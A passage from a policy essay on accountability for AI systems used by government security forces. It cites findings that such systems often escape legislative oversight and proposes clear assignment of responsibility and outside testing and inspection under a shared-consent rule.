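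Companies are badly placed to fill that gap. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid them to keep any data, so they can't see how officials use their systems. Legislatures often lack the necessary access and expertise, and much of the work is secret. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China, finds that systems under central executive control often escape formal oversight, particularly in military and security institutions. When many organisations share responsibility, it is hard to hold any of them to account.

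That second finding is a reason for caution about the consent rule, since three offices that share control could each blame the others. The law would have to specify which office is responsible for each decision. It would also have to let an outside body, such as a legislative committee with security clearance, test every new version before the forces use it and inspect the record of permissions during a count.
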